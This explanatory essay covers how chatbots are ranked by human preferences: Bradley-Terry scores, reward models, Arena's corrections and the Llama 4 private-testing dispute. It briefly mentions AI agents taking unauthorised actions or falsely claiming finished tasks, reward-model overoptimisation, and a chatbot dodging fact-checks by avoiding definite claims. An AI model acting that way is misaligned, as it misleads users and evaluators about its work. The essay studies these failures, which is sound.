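# Modelling human opinions and preferences in order to evaluate general-purpose chatbots

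## How preferences became a measure of chatbots

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini take requests of almost any kind, from algebra homework to wedding speeches. Each uses a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. The companies that build chatbots need to know whether a new version is better than the old one, and everyone else wants to know which chatbot to use. Some requests have a right answer, and a program can check the reply against it. Many requests have no right answer, so developers have come to rely on human preferences instead. They show people two replies to the same request, ask which is better, and turn thousands of these choices into a score.

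A score based on human preferences measures people as well as chatbots. Evaluators decide whom to ask and what to tell them, and choose a formula to combine answers that often conflict. Those decisions amount to a model of human preferences, even if nobody wrote it down.

### What an answer key leaves out

The usual test of a language model is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice exam questions. HumanEval consists of 164 unfinished Python functions. The model completes each one, and a program runs the result to check whether it works. Such tests cost little to run, and anyone can repeat them.

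*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of what conventional benchmarks miss. Two models were given an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. One was LLaMA-13B, which had only learned to continue text, and the other was Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. Both answered that the money supply grows, so the first question alone could not distinguish them. They were then asked to explain how this affects the user's daily life, with three examples. LLaMA repeated itself about the money supply, while Vicuna wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and jobs. Base models like LLaMA scored competitively on conventional benchmarks, although people often disliked their answers to open questions.

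In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) had contractors sort the requests that customers sent to early versions of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering. These customers were using a developers' tool before ChatGPT existed, so the shares don't necessarily describe use today, but they explain why the team distrusted public test sets. The team also compared InstructGPT with two versions of the older GPT-3 model that it had trained on large public collections of language tasks. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's replies 78% and 79% of the time. The comparison somewhat favoured InstructGPT, which had been trained on the same kind of prompts and on the preferences of the same pool of annotators, but that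 advantage alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Fixed tests also become less useful over time. Their questions leak into training data, and the best models eventually all score near the top, so the tests no longer separate them. Findeis (2026), in the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, lists both problems among the reasons for the shift towards human comparisons. People bring new prompts each time, and there is no maximum score when current chatbots are compared with each other. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, add that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes does not exist. Their platform, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors vote between the replies of two anonymous models.

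### Preference, opinion and interest

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for comments on his plan to open a café. The plan is weak because it needs 300 customers a day in a village of 900 people. One reply praises his vision and suggests a name. Another works through the numbers and warns him that he will probably lose his savings, but he prefers the first.

That choice is a preference, a liking for one reply over another. He also thinks villages need more places to meet and banks are too timid with small firms. Those are opinions, views about the world that he might give to a pollster, and he can hold them whichever reply he picks. His interest is what is good for him, which here means keeping his savings, or at least knowing the risk before he spends them. People often prefer the reply that serves their interest, and someone who wants a recipe and picks the clearer one has probably done so. In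 the café case, though, the man prefers a reply that doesn't serve his interest. A year later, with the café closed, he might prefer the other one.

People's opinions can also influence which replies they prefer. Someone may vote for a reply about banks because it agrees with their view. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, cite earlier research in which people prioritised agreement with their own stance and were less sensitive to errors.

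Preferences are harder to interpret when the judge is standing in for the user. OpenAI's annotators had not written the prompts they judged, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that an annotator could misread what a user intended. An annotator reading the café exchange has no savings at stake and might well choose the blunt reply. The business that deploys the chatbot also has its own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues mention a customer who wants a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which its users may not want.

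### Ratings, comparisons and agreement

An annotator can score each reply, say from 1 to 7, or pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. The second method, pairwise comparison, has become the standard for chatbots. Chiang and colleagues chose it because strangers don't share a scoring standard. One visitor might give a 5 to a reply that another would give a 7, but both can say which of two replies they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than scores, and that the comparisons were equally useful for learning what people wanted.

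A vote for one reply does not show how much better it was, or whether both were poor, though Arena has a button for the latter. The number of pairs also grows quickly as models are added. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and getting a reliable result for each would take a great many votes.

Then there is disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their annotators gave the same verdict 72.6% of the time. Whether that is high depends on how often people would agree by luck, and the usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

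κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, compare the same 100 pairs of replies. Ann picks the left-hand reply 60 times and Ben picks it 70 times. They both pick left on 50 pairs and both pick right on 20, so they agree on 70%. If each had chosen at random in those proportions, they would both have picked left 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7) and both right 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3), which makes 54% agreement by chance. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

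Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. Two annotators who each approve 90% of replies at random will agree on about 82% of them. If chance alone would have made OpenAI's annotators agree on half the pairs, their 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Neither number shows why annotators disagree. Carelessness and differences in taste can produce the same kappa, but carelessness calls for better quality control, while differences in taste call for a decision about whose taste should count.

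### From choices to scores

The idea of deriving a scale from people's choices is much older than chatbots. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, which assumed that a thing's impression on us varies from one occasion to the next. People therefore choose inconsistently between things that are close together on the scale and consistently between things that are far apart, so the distance between two things can be estimated from how often people choose one over the other. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave the idea the form that chatbot evaluators now use. R. Duncan Luce generalized it in 1959 to choices among any number of options. In his rule, each option has a weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. With two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

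The model gives every chatbot a single score, and only differences between scores matter. On Arena's scale, which follows the convention of chess ratings, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

If the scores are equal, A's chance of winning is 50%. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and A's chance is 1 / 1.56, or 64%. A then wins about 1.78 times for each time B wins. A lead of 400 points gives A odds of ten to one. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with the natural exponential and without the 400, which changes only the units. A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable.

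If a third chatbot, C, trails B by 100 points, then A leads C by 200. The odds multiply, so the odds that A beats C are 1.78 × 1.78, or about 3.16 to 1, which is a 76% chance. The model gives this figure even if nobody has ever compared A with C. Describing 50 chatbots this way takes 49 free numbers, since one score can be set arbitrarily, instead of 1,225 separate win rates.

Single scores cannot represent every pattern of votes. Voters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each pairing brings out a different weakness. Chiang and colleagues knew that real votes need not follow the formula, and they computed margins of error that hold up in large samples even when it is wrong. Those margins describe uncertainty about the best-fitting score. One score may still be a poor summary of the votes, particularly when the voters fall into camps, since fitting the formula then amounts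 to holding an election under a particular voting rule.

### Reward models and language-model judges

Human judgement is slow and expensive to collect, and much of the later history consists of attempts to use less of it. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which behaviour was better, and fitted a function that predicted the answers. They then trained the software agent to behave in ways the function predicted people would prefer, so people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to specify in code.

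The function that predicts the answers is called a reward model. For chatbots, it takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number that predicts how much people will like the reply. The InstructGPT team built and used one.

1. Annotators ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons.
2. The team took a language model and replaced its last layer, so that it put out a single number where it had previously put out text.
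3. Training adjusted the model until the replies that annotators preferred tended to get the higher numbers.
4. The chatbot wrote replies to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changed the chatbot so that its scores rose.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model again, but compares replies instead of chatbots. For each pair, the training penalty is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred reply, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability. If the preferred reply scores 1 higher, the model has given the annotator's choice a 73% probability and the penalty is 0.31; if it scores 1 lower, the penalty is 1.31. The fourth step has a separate penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Without it, the chatbot may drift towards replies that the reward model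 overrates, so that the predicted score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, a problem called overoptimisation.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2022, annotators preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reward model correctly predicted the choices of annotators it had learned from about 72% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another (about 73%).

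A language-model judge does a similar job without special training on human comparisons. The tester prompts a general model such as GPT-4 to assess replies. Zheng and colleagues distinguished three forms, in which the judge picks the better of two replies, marks a single reply, or marks with the help of a reference solution. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for such judges, contrasts pairwise judges, which see both replies together, with reward models, which score each reply separately so that the higher score wins. A judge can also give its reasons in words. Experiments are needed to show how closely either method matches human votes. Zheng and colleagues reported over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human judges, about the same as between humans.

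### What has to be known before the score means anything

A preference score combines the judgments of a particular group of people, at a particular time, using a particular rule, so it already contains assumptions about those people. If the assumptions are poor, collecting more votes only makes the wrong number more precise. This is the simplest argument for examining the people behind a score and modelling their preferences before trusting it.

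Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about whose judgments shaped their results. Their annotators were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied the prompts, and OpenAI had picked those customers from a waitlist that started with its own employees. Annotators put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They were also told to reward replies that acknowledged the limits of what could be known, and the researchers suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions. Only one annotator judged most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where a second would have disagreed.

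Some of the assumptions are explicit in the mathematics. Christiano and colleagues reasonably supposed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so their model never gave any choice more than a 95% chance, however large the difference in quality. Arena's basic formula has no such term. Pooling votes from different months in one leaderboard relies on a less visible assumption, that voters' standards stay the same over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena's votes to examine this assumption. Many of the chatbots on Arena are fixed versions, so a change in their results cannot come from a change in the chatbot itself.

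These problems would matter little if rankings stayed the same regardless of who voted, when they voted and how the votes were added up. There is some evidence that who votes makes little difference. OpenAI hired a second group of annotators who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. A reward model also predicted the choices of annotators it had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, less than three percentage points below its accuracy for those it had. But the second group came from the same two labour suppliers, and InstructGPT was plainly better than GPT-3, so almost any sample of people would have preferred it. The choice of judges matters more when chatbots are close in quality, as they usually are at the top of a leaderboard.

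A more radical reply is that evaluators should rely much less on preferences and more on checks that don't require a theory of what people like. They can run the code a chatbot writes and look up the factual claims it makes. If it acts as an airline's customer-service agent, they can simulate a customer's problem and see whether the chatbot resolves it. Tau-bench, one of the tests that Findeis surveys, was built for roughly this purpose. Where no outcome can settle whether a reply is good, evaluators can list what a good reply must do and check each reply against the list.

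The Federal Reserve example partly supports this view. GPT-4, acting as judge, praised Vicuna's three examples as relevant and accurate. Yet Vicuna had written that the bond purchases might push up the cost of mortgages and car loans, when such purchases ordinarily push interest rates down. Vicuna's reply was the better of the two, but it was wrong on a point that any economics textbook could have settled. Answer keys can also make judges more accurate. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade replies to ten mathematics questions, showing it the replies in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, that fell to 3. Findeis gave language-model judges web search and code execution, which often, but not always, improved their verdicts.

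The InstructGPT project also had annotators judge replies against written standards. When a task relied on a text that the user supplied, annotators could check whether the reply added anything that the text did not contain. InstructGPT's replies did so in 21% of cases and GPT-3's in 41%, which is more informative than a vote alone. The project first asked annotators whether a reply was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it required too much guessing about how someone would use the reply. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the reply contained violent content. People still had to choose those questions, and they must decide how much a failure on one should weigh against a success on another, so a written standard also depends on preferences. It does have the considerable advantage that outsiders can read it and argue with it.

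Zheng and colleagues recommended using both kinds of test together, which seems right but leaves open how much weight each should get. For code and arithmetic, the case for checking outcomes is very strong. The café plan is harder to score. A program can verify the sums in a reply, and a written standard can require a chatbot to mention a fatal flaw when there is one. But sensible people differ on how bluntly to tell this particular man and how much encouragement to leave in, so a score for that part of the reply has to come from somebody's preferences.

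## Arena: turning public votes into a ranking

Arena collects such preferences from anyone who visits its website. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It is now a company, and its customers include the laboratories whose chatbots it ranks.

### From one vote to a score

Suppose the man with the café plan pastes it into Arena. Two replies appear side by side without the models' names. He can vote for the left one, the right one, a tie or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until he can decide. After he votes, the site reveals which models wrote the replies and draws new models for his next message, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Visitors can also compare models they have picked by name, but those votes don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty out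 of the result, unless a reply reveals its maker. Chiang and colleagues therefore discarded conversations that contained words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

Arena chooses which models answer a visitor's request. In the design that Chiang and colleagues published, the site favours pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, typically closely matched models that have seldom been compared. The fit corrects for this by giving less weight to each vote on a pair that is shown more often, so if the site shows one pair ten times as often as another, each vote on the first pair counts a tenth as much. In a simulation, choosing pairs at random took 54% more votes than this method to estimate the win rates between pairs equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the scores.

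The café owner's vote then enters the Bradley–Terry fit with all the others. Suppose the two models have been compared 1,000 times, the first has won 600, and neither has been compared with any other model. The first leads by 70.4 points. If the café owner votes for the second, the lead falls to 70.0.

Each score has a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which votes came in. A worked example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 1,124 and an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. If a rival scored 1,120, with an interval from 1,113 to 1,127, the votes would not be enough to tell which model was ahead. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, meaning the best and worst ranks the intervals allow. If every other model were far behind, these two would each have a spread of first to second.

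The ranking is useful only if visitors vote carefully. To test this, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. Visitors agreed with an individual student 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time in one set of battles and 90% in the other. The researchers attributed most of the gap to visitors' mistakes and overlooked factual errors. The students also favoured the stronger model more often than visitors did. GPT-4 Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the visitors' votes and in 87% and 89% of the two students' votes. Careless voting made the models look closer in quality than they were but did not change their order.

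### The voters and the customers

In January 2024 Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. By June 2026 it claimed more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. The vote count needs some caution, because on the same day Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the number of comparisons at "more than 10 million". The two totals may not cover the same things.

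Less is known about who these people are. Chiang and colleagues expected most early voters to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. The audience of 10 million is probably broader, but Arena's descriptions of it don't give each group's share.

A model's overall score also depends on the mix of requests voters make, because it averages over all of them. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% of the time on recommending films. If more visitors had asked about films, GPT-4's overall lead would have been smaller, even with both models unchanged. Arena now publishes separate rankings for coding, for eight occupational fields and for expert-level prompts, which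 make up only 5.5% of the total. These rankings help readers who know what they need a chatbot for.

Arena makes its money from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells laboratories and other firms detailed analyses of how people respond to their models. By June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million, although Constantin notes that customers pay by usage, so the revenue may not recur. Laboratories also use the site to test unreleased models under codenames.

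Arena has a conflict of interest because it ranks its own customers. It has a reason to keep them happy, but also a reason to keep the ranking credible, since that is what it sells. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can rerun the fit on those votes but cannot check the ones it keeps private.

### Style control

A long reply with headings and bullet points may win votes that a plainer reply with the same content would lose. Since August 2024 Arena has had a correction for this, called style control. It adds the differences in length and formatting between the two replies to the fit as extra variables. With a single style variable, the formula becomes

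log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + β × (style of A's reply − style of B's reply)

The fit estimates β and the scores together from the votes. Suppose chatbot A beats B 60% of the time, which alone implies a lead of about 70 points, and A's replies are usually twice as long. If doubling the length adds 40 points, as estimated from all the votes, A's style-controlled lead is 30 points, or a 54% chance of winning when the replies are equally long. The fit can separate the effect of length from that of the chatbot itself because the same chatbot writes some long replies and some short ones.

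This assumes that style affects votes equally for every voter and every kind of request. But in August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on web-search replies differently from votes in ordinary chat, and it made the plain Bradley–Terry fit the default for its search leaderboard while it investigated.

Style control also assumes that style can be separated from content, but often it can't. A reply to the café owner may be long because it works out how many coffees he must sell to pay the rent. Style control attributes part of that reply's success to its length, so the chatbot gets less credit for the calculation.

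Preferring good formatting can also be reasonable. A table of monthly costs is easier to check than the same figures in a paragraph, and the man is right to prefer it. Arena agrees that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", but worries more that polish hides errors. Style control doesn't address that problem well, because it takes the same credit from a polished reply whether the reply is true or false. The controlled score suits a reader who wants to compare what chatbots know, but the uncontrolled score may be more useful to someone choosing a chatbot to use, since they will get its formatting along with its answers.

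### Votes from direct chats

Visitors can also chat with one model of their choice, without voting. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. It started counting the votes on 12 May and planned to add those from the previous two months, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The requests in these battles are longer and harder than usual, follow an earlier conversation, and more often involve code or detailed instructions. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena uses only the votes that pick a winner.

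Arena found that the new votes were biased towards the reply on the left and towards models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. It added a variable for each bias to the fit, much as it does for style. Suppose the left-hand position adds 10 points and a company match adds 15. The café owner has been talking to one of Anthropic's Claude models, and the site now shows him a Gemini model on the left and another Claude model on the right. If the two have equal scores, the fit predicts that Claude will be 5 points ahead in this battle. The scores change only if results differ from that prediction.

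Removing the left-hand bias is easy to defend, since nobody has a reason to prefer a reply for being on the left. The company bias is harder to interpret, and Arena's announcement doesn't explain it. A Claude model may simply continue another Claude model's conversation more smoothly, in which case the advantage comes from the set-up and should be removed. But people choose which model to chat with, and those who chose Claude may like the way Claude models write, in which case the correction removes a real preference. The correction also uses the same number for every company, so if one company's users are unusually loyal, some of that loyalty will still affect the scores.

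### Why near-copies break the formula

The corrections so far add or subtract points and leave the Bradley–Terry formula in place. That formula makes a strong claim, that two chatbots' results against everyone else fix the odds between them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they labelled each pair of models as versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from one laboratory, or unrelated. They then gave each kind of pair a multiplier, k:

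log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B)

Unrelated pairs have a k of 1 by definition. If the ordinary formula were right, the related pairs would have a k of 1 too.

| Pair of models | k, ties dropped | k, ties as half wins | k, 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Others from one laboratory | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

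A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. In the main data, the multiplier was larger for more closely related models, although the figure for versions is fairly rough, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76. A newer and much smaller set of votes from 2025 suggests the same pattern but is not conclusive on its own.

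Economists and psychologists have expected something like this since 1960, when Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's rule with the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. In the café plan example, if the two replies come from unrelated chatbots, one may be warm and chatty and the other brisk, with a table. Voters differ over which style they like, and those differences can affect the votes more than the fact that one reply gets the rent wrong. Two versions of the same chatbot would write nearly the same reply, so if only one of them gets the rent wrong, most voters who notice will choose the other.

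Thurstone's model, in which impressions vary at random around a score, expresses this in numbers. For near-copies much of the variation is shared, and it cancels when a voter compares them. If the variation has a correlation of ρ between related models and none between unrelated ones, then

k = 1 / √(1 − ρ)

and a k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of 0.47. Unrelated models probably have some variation in common too, which would make the true correlation between relatives higher.

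Consistent with this, versions of one model tied in 44% of their battles, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Voters who see no difference between near-copies call a tie, and those who do see one tend to agree about which reply is better. The size of the effect therefore depends on how the analyst treats ties. Under Arena's usual method, which counts a tie as half a win for each side, the multiplier for versions falls to 1.19.

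Bakshi and colleagues also measured how alike the models' replies were, and found that similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did. This supports the idea that voters look at what differs. But the researchers say they cannot rule out another explanation. Perhaps half the voters love one laboratory's chatty tone and the other half hate it. Voters would then split when one of that laboratory's models was compared with another laboratory's, but not when two of its own models were compared. The single score would hide this disagreement among voters.

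The leaderboard as a whole changed little when the researchers allowed for family relations between models. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, and no model moved more than three places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the odd results between related models have little effect on the order. They matter more to a laboratory asking whether its new version beats the old one, because the published scores make the two look too evenly matched. The laboratory can correct for this by having people compare the two versions directly. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points.

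### Adding factual accuracy

In July 2026, Arena added an optional setting to its text and search leaderboards that combines votes with a fact check, to address errors that voters miss. The ranking without the check remains the default.

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles, and a program splits each reply into separate claims.
2. It keeps the claims that are objective and that someone could check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, true or not. "The current president is doing a good job" is an opinion and does not.
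3. A system of search agents, language models that look things up, gives each claim a probability of being true. Arena adjusts these probabilities against a set of claims whose truth has already been established.
4. The reply with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.
5. One Bradley–Terry fit then looks for the scores that best explain the votes and the factual results together. By default the facts get 25% of the weight and the votes get 75%.

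When a chatbot makes no checkable claims, Arena scores the factual comparison as a tie if its rival's claims are true on the whole, and as a loss for the rival if they are false. A chatbot could therefore do well on facts by refusing to say anything definite. Arena relies on the votes to penalise this, since people dislike uninformative replies.

The first run covered more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In ordinary text battles, replies averaged five claims each, and 87% of the claims were true. Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their preference scores. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Arena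 found that nearly every developer's models had risen in preference score over time, but that only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual.

The weak correlation shows that votes are a poor substitute for checking claims, at least among the models on these leaderboards. The search agents could catch a mistake like Vicuna's about mortgage costs. Voters may still care about truth, since most replies contain few false claims and a voter who knows nothing about the subject can't spot them.

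Because the method averages over claims, a reply with two trivial true claims scores higher than one with nineteen useful true claims and one false one. It also gives every claim the same importance. If a reply to the café owner gets the village's population right and the food-safety rules wrong, it scores one out of two, though only the food-safety error could shut him down. The warning he most needs, that he will probably lose his savings, may not count at all, because it is a forecast that nobody can look up. The 25% weight is also a choice. Arena says it is enough to keep an inaccurate model from reaching the top, but no number of votes or checked claims could show that 25% is a better weight than 40%.

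### Leaderboards for agents

Agents are chatbots that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. The user may see only the result, which makes a simple vote between two replies less informative. Arena opened its Agent Arena leaderboard on 4 June 2026. In addition to votes, the leaderboard uses signals from real sessions, including whether the user downloads the files, expresses disapproval or has to try again.

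Such signals are plentiful and don't require anyone to vote, but somebody has to decide what they mean. If the café owner downloads a spreadsheet, he may be pleased with it or want to find out why the totals look wrong. Arena has already had to redefine two of its signals. Its "steerability" score originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake straight after the user corrected it. This gave agents more chances to earn credit the more mistakes they made, and none if they got the work right first time. Since 30 September the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge.

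On 12 October, Arena changed a score for command-line work in a similar way. The old version measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, so it ignored sessions in which nothing failed. The new version counts failures per command, using a language model to identify them. Many agents' positions shifted because Arena had changed its definition of good work, although the agents' behaviour in those sessions was the same.

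Arena added another leaderboard, the Alignment Index, on 8 October. It uses agent sessions to measure failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and claiming to have finished a task that isn't done. Votes are badly suited to catching that last failure, because a user who believes the claim may be satisfied.

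## Llama 4 and private testing: choosing models by their Arena score

Laboratories have good reason to pursue a high Arena rank, because it brings publicity and customers. In April 2025, Meta advertised a rank near the top, but the model that earned it was not the one Meta released.

### Two versions of Maverick

Anyone could download Llama 4 Maverick, but Meta's launch announcement cited the Arena score of a different version. The software developer Willison's *llama 4* quotes the announcement, which mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Meta had tuned this version to appeal to voters and did not release it. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its replies as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The experimental version ranked second on the leaderboard, but fifth with style control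 switched on.

On 8 April Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, so that anyone could read the replies voters had chosen. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena also promised to change its policies and test the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

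The fall of thirty places may exaggerate the difference in quality, since The Decoder noted that many models' scores differed only slightly. Meta had also called the model that scored 1417 experimental, but most readers of the announcement would have wrongly assumed that the released model had earned that score.

Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, requires a laboratory to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. This addresses the Maverick problem only if someone notices the difference. A laboratory could still test many models in private and release the one with the highest score.

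### An audit by competitors

Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of letting a few large companies do this on a scale that others did not know was possible. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. It draws on records of about 2 million battles and on leaderboard snapshots covering 243 public models from 42 developers.

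Arena's published data left out private tests, so the team collected its own. From January to March 2025, a program entered about 150 battles a day and asked the anonymous models who they were. In 5,864 battles it found 27 codenamed models that identified themselves as Meta's, 10 as Google's and 7 as Amazon's. A smaller search of Arena's leaderboard for image tasks found 16 more from Meta. Models' answers about their origins can be wrong, and some of Arena's own experimental systems claimed to be ChatGPT. Still, 17 of Meta's 27 named Meta or Llama at least ten times each, so the count is probably about right. The search took place while Meta was preparing Llama 4, and another company might have had the most models in a different three months.

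The researchers could not see the private models' scores, so they could not tell how much Meta had gained by testing 27 models instead of one.

They also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the battles the team recorded, while the startup Reka's share never exceeded 3.3%. The OpenAI figure comes from only 100 battles, and comparing busiest days exaggerates the gap, but chance cannot explain a tenfold difference.

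By spring 2025 Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected between 88% and 89% of the models that anyone can download and 80% of proprietary models, a smaller gap than the paper's claims of unfairness might suggest.

Removing a model can distort the scores of those that remain. In one of the team's simulations, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. When D was removed before the second kind became common, B's score still counted its easy wins over D, but B never faced D on the tasks where D was stronger. The order of the other models also changed. The win rates were invented, so the simulation shows how removing models could distort scores but not how much this has affected Arena.

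A company whose models appear often also receives more of the voters' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. Of the prompts in their December 2024 sample, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, they trained a small Cohere model three times, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training mix. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o to judge its replies against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

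| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-like requests, as judged by GPT-4o, while accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly.

### How much choosing the best score adds

Suppose a laboratory submits ten variants that voters like equally well, each with a true score of 1,200. Each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, so about two thirds of the measurements land within 10 points of the true score. According to a formula in the paper, reaching that precision takes roughly 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents. Some variants will score above 1,200 by luck and others below, and the laboratory publishes only the highest score.

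The largest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle. The published score will therefore average about 1,215, which is 15 points too high, although no variant is better than any other. (Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, 10 × √(2 ln 10), which gives an upper limit of about 21 points.)

Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. The spread of the measured scores then combines luck with the real differences:

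total spread = √(spread from luck² + spread of true scores²)

The table shows how far the best measured score lies above the variants' average true score, assuming a standard error of 10 points throughout.

| Variants tested | All equally good | True scores with a standard deviation of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 10 | 15 | 41 |
| 20 | 19 | 50 |
| 27 | 20 | 54 |
| 50 | 22 | 61 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* says in one summary that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, but its main text and an appendix put the gain at about 50 points from twenty variants. A true spread of 25 points among the variants would produce that 50-point gain.

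To gain 100 points by choosing the highest-scoring of ten variants, a laboratory would need the variants' measured scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points. Luck contributes a standard deviation of only 10 points, and because variances add, the true scores would need a standard deviation of about 64. Two variants picked at random would then differ by about 72 points on average, enough for voters to choose the better one 60% of the time. Laboratories could perhaps produce such variants by giving them very different styles. But only about 2 of the 100 points would then come from luck. The rest would reflect voters' real preference for the chosen variant, so new votes would largely confirm the score.

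### Arena's reply

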